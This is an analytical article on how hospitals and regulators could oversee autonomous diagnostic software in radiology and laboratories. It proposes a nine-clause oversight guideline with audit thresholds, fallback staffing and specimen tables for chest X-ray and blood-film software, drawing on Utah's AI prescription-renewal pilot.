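Under the plan, if several cleared patients turned out to have significant cancer, the hospital would treat this as a suspected serious incident. It would tell the manufacturer and the authorities at once and keep the scans and the software's outputs as evidence. The manufacturer would generally have to report within 15 days, or 10 if a patient had died. If the problem affected only certain scanner settings, the hospital could send scans made with those settings to radiologists and keep using the software for the rest.

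The researchers argue that reading every scan would defeat the purpose of the system if studies had shown that it rules out cancer about as accurately as expert radiologists. They also doubt that hospitals can rely on clinicians' vigilance, which may decline with routine use. But they do not say what share of cleared scans to re-read or how many missed cancers should lead a hospital to stop using the system. They call on regulators and standards bodies for clearer guidance.

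Audits may be more practical for suspected prostate cancer than for breast screening if misses are more common. For example, a hospital could show a miss rate below 2% by re-reading only 150 scans and finding no misses. But a second reading cannot establish that a patient has no cancer, because radiologists also miss some cancers on MRI.

### Who reads when the software stops?

Returning to full reading could more than quadruple the radiologists' work. In the earlier German example, Vara's certificate would allow as few as 433 readings per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 2,000 for ordinary double reading.

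Suppose a unit screens 1,000 women a week and has reduced its staff to match the 433 weekly readings. Returning to double reading for four weeks would require 8,000 readings, but the staff could complete only about 1,730. The unit would also have to decide what to do about mammograms the software had cleared before anyone noticed the fault. Re-reading two weeks' worth would add 1,134 mammograms to the workload.

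Finding extra radiologists at short notice would be difficult in Britain. Nash and colleagues cite a national shortfall of 30%, which could reach 40% by 2028, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. Neighbouring hospitals might be unable to help if they used the same software and had to stop using it at the same time. This could be a serious problem in Germany if its screening programme adopted autonomous reporting, because Vara says more than half of the programme uses its software.

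A screening unit could temporarily use one reader instead of two, or postpone invitations. An emergency department cannot postpone its chest X-rays, so it would need more reserve capacity. Stopping the software only on the affected machines would also reduce the extra work.

Regular audits would preserve some of this capacity by setting aside time for radiologists to read cleared cases. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random selection of normal films to keep up their skill at recognising them, and the audit sample could serve the same purpose.

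Keeping enough radiologists to take over all the reading if the software is stopped would remove much of the salary savings, although they could do less urgent work while the software was running. Without them, supervisors would have a strong reason to set wide limits or explain away a warning, because stopping the software would leave patients waiting for results.

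## What must a guideline on oversight specify?

A guideline on oversight must state which decision the software may make and for which patients, who supervises it, and what would end its permission to make that decision. The phrase "appropriate oversight" specifies none of this, since it could mean anything from reading every film to checking monthly figures.

A hospital or regulator could adopt the nine clauses below. The list is an original synthesis, although published proposals supply parts of it.

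1. Decision: the exact result the software may issue, and what happens if nobody acts on it.
2. Patients: who is eligible and who is not, in terms that staff can check.
3. Referral: the cases that always go to a person.
4. Reviewer: the qualification, time and authority that person must have.
5. Evidence: the results that allow a move from reviewing every case to supervising the system.
6. Limits and fallback: the figures that return cases to human reading, and who then reads them.
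7. Responsible person: a named individual who can stop the system alone.
8. Information: what the patient is told about who examined the case.
9. Withdrawal: when permission expires, what ends it sooner, and what happens to results already issued.

### Utah's rules for prescriptions

Utah has tried a graded rule of this kind, though for prescription renewals rather than diagnosis. An AI agent from the company Doctronic may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lasts 12 months. The agent may not issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A clinician reviews the first 250 refills, then staff check 10% of cases and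 eventually only random ones (HLTH, 2026).

Published accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* counts patients, while Fortune (2026) counts renewals in each category of medication. If there were, hypothetically, 20 categories, Fortune's version would require 5,000 reviews. A clause on evidence therefore has to specify the unit as well as the number.

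A guideline must also set a pass mark before a pilot begins, or the people running the pilot can choose one that fits the results. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Whether a rejection rate of about 9% is acceptable depends on the reasons, since a redundant refill matters less than a dangerous drug interaction. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review.

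### Decisions, patients and referrals

A guideline must specify exactly which actions the software may take. "The software may assist with normal films" could mean that it labels them or that it reports them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) sets a more precise limit. Its system, g-AMIE, interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice, including any diagnosis or management plan. A physician reviews the case, edits the advice and authorises its release. *From chat to act*, an article on AI agents in rheumatology, similarly recommends listing which actions software may take alone and which need a person's approval.

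For the clause on patients, Shujaat proposes a "clinical operating domain", which sets out the setting, type of patient, procedure, equipment and contraindications for which developers have validated a system. It also includes a reversibility window, the time in which staff can still undo an error. The window is useful for audits of X-rays, because re-reading cleared films within a day could correct a missed lung nodule before it did much harm but might be too late for a collapsed lung.

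Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, shows how to write the referral clause. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the agent must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for one. A clause that said only "complex cases go to a clinician" would leave staff or software to decide which cases are complex.

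Exclusions work only if someone can apply them. Software that receives only an X-ray has no record that the patient is losing weight, so the order form needs a box for weight loss, and a film with an incomplete form should go to a radiologist.

A rule that sends "uncertain" cases to a person depends on the software's confidence scores being reliable. Of 1,000 results given 99% confidence, about 990 should be right. In a survey for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians rejected autonomous prescribing without this kind of calibration. They also accepted more liability when the software displayed its uncertainty.

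### Who may review, and how fast?

Under Recommendation 33 of Britain's National Commission, healthcare providers should make sure staff are well equipped to use AI, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. A guideline would have to specify how staff can demonstrate this. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports that no nationally or internationally validated certificate exists. It proposes that trainees read cases with and without AI under supervision and record which of the AI's suggestions they accept, change or reject. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, considers credentials for individual AI tools, with training on each tool's known failures.

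For rule-out software, the test should include abnormal films that the software called normal. The eye-tracking experiment with English mammogram readers showed that experience alone is a poor substitute for testing.

The guideline should also set a maximum number of cases a reviewer checks per hour. The European Society of Radiology has called for research on oversight thresholds, so any limit is a judgement for now. Reviewers' authority is easier to define. They should be able to overrule the software without a manager's approval, and productivity targets should not penalise them for taking longer.

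### When can review become lighter?

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three stages for systems based on language models. The software first flags discrepancies, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally acts directly in narrowly defined cases under continued supervision. Each stage requires more evidence than the one before, and the last requires "convincing" evidence of safe and stable behaviour. A hospital would still have to set a numerical threshold for "convincing". All three are affiliated with a health technology company, and their paper presents a framework without reporting a trial.

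*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* bases its approach on medical training, where learners observe, work under direct and then indirect supervision, and finally practise independently. Trust applies to a particular task, so a student whom doctors trust to take one patient's history may need close supervision when taking another's.

But medical training does not supply ready-made criteria. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility* found that pathology training programmes differ in how closely they supervise residents, and that the profession has not agreed which tasks suit the lightest supervision. A guideline that told hospitals to supervise software as they do trainees would leave them with the same disagreement.

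PHTI suggests that the evidence required should depend on how much the software does alone. A retrospective review might be enough for an assistive tool, while a tool that starts treatment independently might need prospective monitoring and explicit safety floors (minimum standards it must keep meeting). These floors could become stricter if harm increased.

Reporting standards help hospitals judge such evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* draws on two reporting checklists, CONSORT-AI for randomised trials and DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluations. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI state the software version, the expertise users need and how the output contributed to decisions, and they analyse errors. A guideline could require manufacturers to follow these checklists, but the checklists set no minimum standard for the results.

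The review also states the basis for each of its recommendations, such as a legal requirement, direct evidence or the author's judgement. A guideline on oversight should do the same, so that hospitals can see which numbers might change with later evidence.

### Who can stop it, and what patients should know

On 6 October 2026, the British government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the acceptance does not immediately change the law. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that the recommendations include a power to withdraw approval from products that stop working effectively.

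To use such a power quickly, a regulator would need to define "effectively" in advance. Otherwise, the manufacturer could argue that each bad month was due to chance. An expiry date like the one in Utah's agreement would also help, because use would end unless someone justified continuing it.

Even when a contract divides duties between a hospital and a manufacturer, someone has to act when an alarm goes off at night. The guideline should require a named person and a deputy, each able to stop the system without a committee's approval. It should also require a plan for who reads the cases after the system is stopped.

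Telling patients that "AI was used in your care" is too vague, because it is true whether a radiologist read the X-ray or nobody did. The Health Foundation explored public views in workshops with 78 people in three British cities. According to the MHRA, the participants made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. People with those views would probably want to know if no radiologist had seen their X-ray.

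### A specimen for chest X-rays

The wording and numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a clinic takes 400 eligible chest X-rays a week, and its software classifies 30% of them as normal.

| Clause | Advisory version | Decisive version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The software labels films "probably normal", and a radiologist writes every report | The software issues "no abnormality seen" as the final report |
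| Patients | All adults | Adult outpatients on listed machines, except those with earlier cancer, recent chest surgery, weight loss or coughing of blood |
| Referral | Every film | Every film the software does not clear, poor images, incomplete order forms, and requests from doctors or patients |
| Reviewer | A radiologist tested on the software's misses opens every film, reads at most 30 an hour and may overrule any label | An equally qualified radiologist reads a random 10% of cleared films, unmarked in the ordinary worklist |
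| Evidence | Radiologists perform at least as well with the labels as without them | Radiologists re-read 3,000 films the software would have cleared and find no important miss |
| Limits and fallback | Staff hide the labels if disagreement doubles in a month | Radiologists read every film if the cleared share moves seven points in a week, or audits find two important misses in a year |
| Responsible person | Named head of radiology | Named radiologist and deputy, either of whom can stop the software |
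| Information | "A radiologist read this X-ray with help from software" | "Software reported this X-ray. No radiologist has looked at it. You can ask for one to do so" |
| Withdrawal | Use ends if the annual review fails | Permission lapses after 12 months unless renewed, and radiologists re-read films cleared since the last satisfactory check |

If there were no important misses in 3,000 films, the clinic could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the miss rate is below about one in 1,000. The clinic would need about six months to collect the films, and radiologists would still report every film during that time. The seven-point limit is about three standard deviations of the weekly share.

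The decisive version also depends on local law. In Britain, for example, the radiation regulations still require a person to evaluate every exposure.

### A specimen for blood films

This example, also original, is for software that sorts photographed white blood cells into types. The laboratory reports the share of each type, including neutrophils, the most common.

| Clause | Advisory version | Decisive version |
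|---|---|---|
| Decision | The software suggests a type for each cell, and a technologist confirms it | The software releases the shares of normal white-cell types |
| Patients | All patients | Adults with a mildly high or low count, except those with known blood disease, recent chemotherapy or an analyser warning of abnormal cells |
| Referral | Every film, with suspected leukaemia going to a specialist | Possible abnormal cells, poor staining, fewer than 200 cells, or a neutrophil share more than ten points from the analyser's |
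| Reviewer | A trained technologist views every cell image and can use the microscope | A trained technologist examines a random 10% of released films by microscope, without seeing the software's answer |
| Evidence | The confirmed results agree with microscopy on the laboratory's own films | No misses in 300 films known to contain leukaemia cells, or in 3,000 routine films the software would have released |
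| Limits and fallback | Staff switch off suggestions if a control slide fails | Technologists classify every film if a control slide fails or the stain changes, until repeat tests pass |
| Responsible person | Laboratory director | Laboratory director, with a named deputy on each shift |
| Information | A general notice that the laboratory uses AI | The report tells the doctor that no person viewed the cells |
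| Withdrawal | Use ends if the annual review fails | Permission lapses after 12 months, or after an update until staff repeat the tests |

The minimum of 200 cells reduces the risk that the sample contains no abnormal ones. If 1% of a patient's white cells are leukaemic, a random sample of 100 contains no leukaemic cells about 37% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 13% of the time. Software that classified every cell correctly would still miss patients whose samples contained none, as would a technologist who counted the same cells. This is why the specimen excludes patients for whom the analyser gave a warning.

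The decisive version goes beyond what US regulations describe for current classifiers.

### Fixed levels or case-by-case scope?

Fixed levels are easy to write into law and let a hospital compare products, but they may not match how products work. On the three-level scale in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a clinician reviews the output of Level 2 systems before acting. Level 3 systems run the whole process, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and no current system fully achieves this. ChestLink is certified to report a normal X-ray without a clinician, but it does not run the whole process, so it fits neither level. A rule that applied only from Level 3 would not cover it.

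A discussion paper for Britain's National Commission proposed tiers of regulation based on how autonomous an AI agent is. Patient Safety Learning reports that the commissioners welcomed the idea but wanted further work on other factors that should determine the level of regulation. The Commission's final recommendations, described in techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, include regulating each medical function of a product that has several.

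Setting the scope case by case fits products better but takes more work, and hospitals could end up with rules that nobody can compare. A national template could reduce this problem by fixing the nine clauses and the minimum standards while letting hospitals set narrower limits. Permission would then depend on the function and the patients, and the level would serve only as a label. The three-question test could determine whether a function needs the advisory or the decisive version.

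### One rule for radiology and laboratories?

Both examples use the same clauses, which suggests that one guideline could cover both fields. A shared guideline would also prevent a hospital from applying a weaker definition of "review" in one department than in another.

The checks and numbers still need separate annexes for the laboratory and radiology. A laboratory can compare the software's neutrophil share with the analyser's, which uses a different method and counts many more cells. It can also ask for another blood sample. A radiology department usually has no independent measurement of what an X-ray should show, and another X-ray means more radiation.

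The annexes should also be divided by what the software does, not by which department owns it. Laboratory software that classifies blood cells interprets images, so the evidence it needs is closer to that for X-ray software than to that for a potassium result, which can follow ordinary autoverification rules.

### Does strict review cost patients through delay?

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* requires a person to verify every AI output. Participants in PHTI's workshop argued that autonomous software should be compared with the care patients actually get, which may be poor or absent, rather than with ideal care. They were discussing high blood pressure and mental health, where many people go untreated. A patient waiting for an X-ray report will usually get one eventually, so in radiology the argument is strongest where the wait is long.

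A hypothetical hospital X-rays 520 patients a year who have lung cancer visible on the film. If software reports normal films without a radiologist, it wrongly clears five of these patients, and each waits an extra year for a diagnosis, which adds 1,825 days of delay. Total delay still falls if radiologists use the time they save to report the other 515 films sooner and shorten those patients' average wait by more than about three and a half days.

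Total days of delay are a crude measure, because a year's delay can make a curable cancer incurable, while a four-day delay rarely will. Radiologists would also have missed some of the five cancers. The hospital would need its own figures for waiting times, missed cancers and the harm from each kind of delay.

Supporters of strict review can also cite triage software, which could shorten the wait for most patients with cancer without releasing any unchecked normal reports. This works if the department can eventually read every film. If 1,000 films arrive each week and radiologists can read only 900, the films at the back of the queue may never be read, leaving those patients without a report.

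A guideline could allow a temporary exception for such departments. The software would issue a provisional normal report at once, clearly marked as unchecked, and a radiologist would read the film within a fixed time, such as 14 days. The department would need enough radiologists to meet the deadline, so the exception would help with a backlog but not a permanent shortage.

In a permanent shortage, a regulator would have to decide whether to accept unread films. PHTI reports that health systems with few resources may accept weaker evidence when the alternative is clearly worse. But members of the public in the Health Foundation's workshops did not want AI to lead to worse care for any group, and weaker evidence requirements could leave poorer areas with the least tested software. The regulator could keep the same evidence requirements everywhere and pay for the audits in hospitals that cannot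 afford them.
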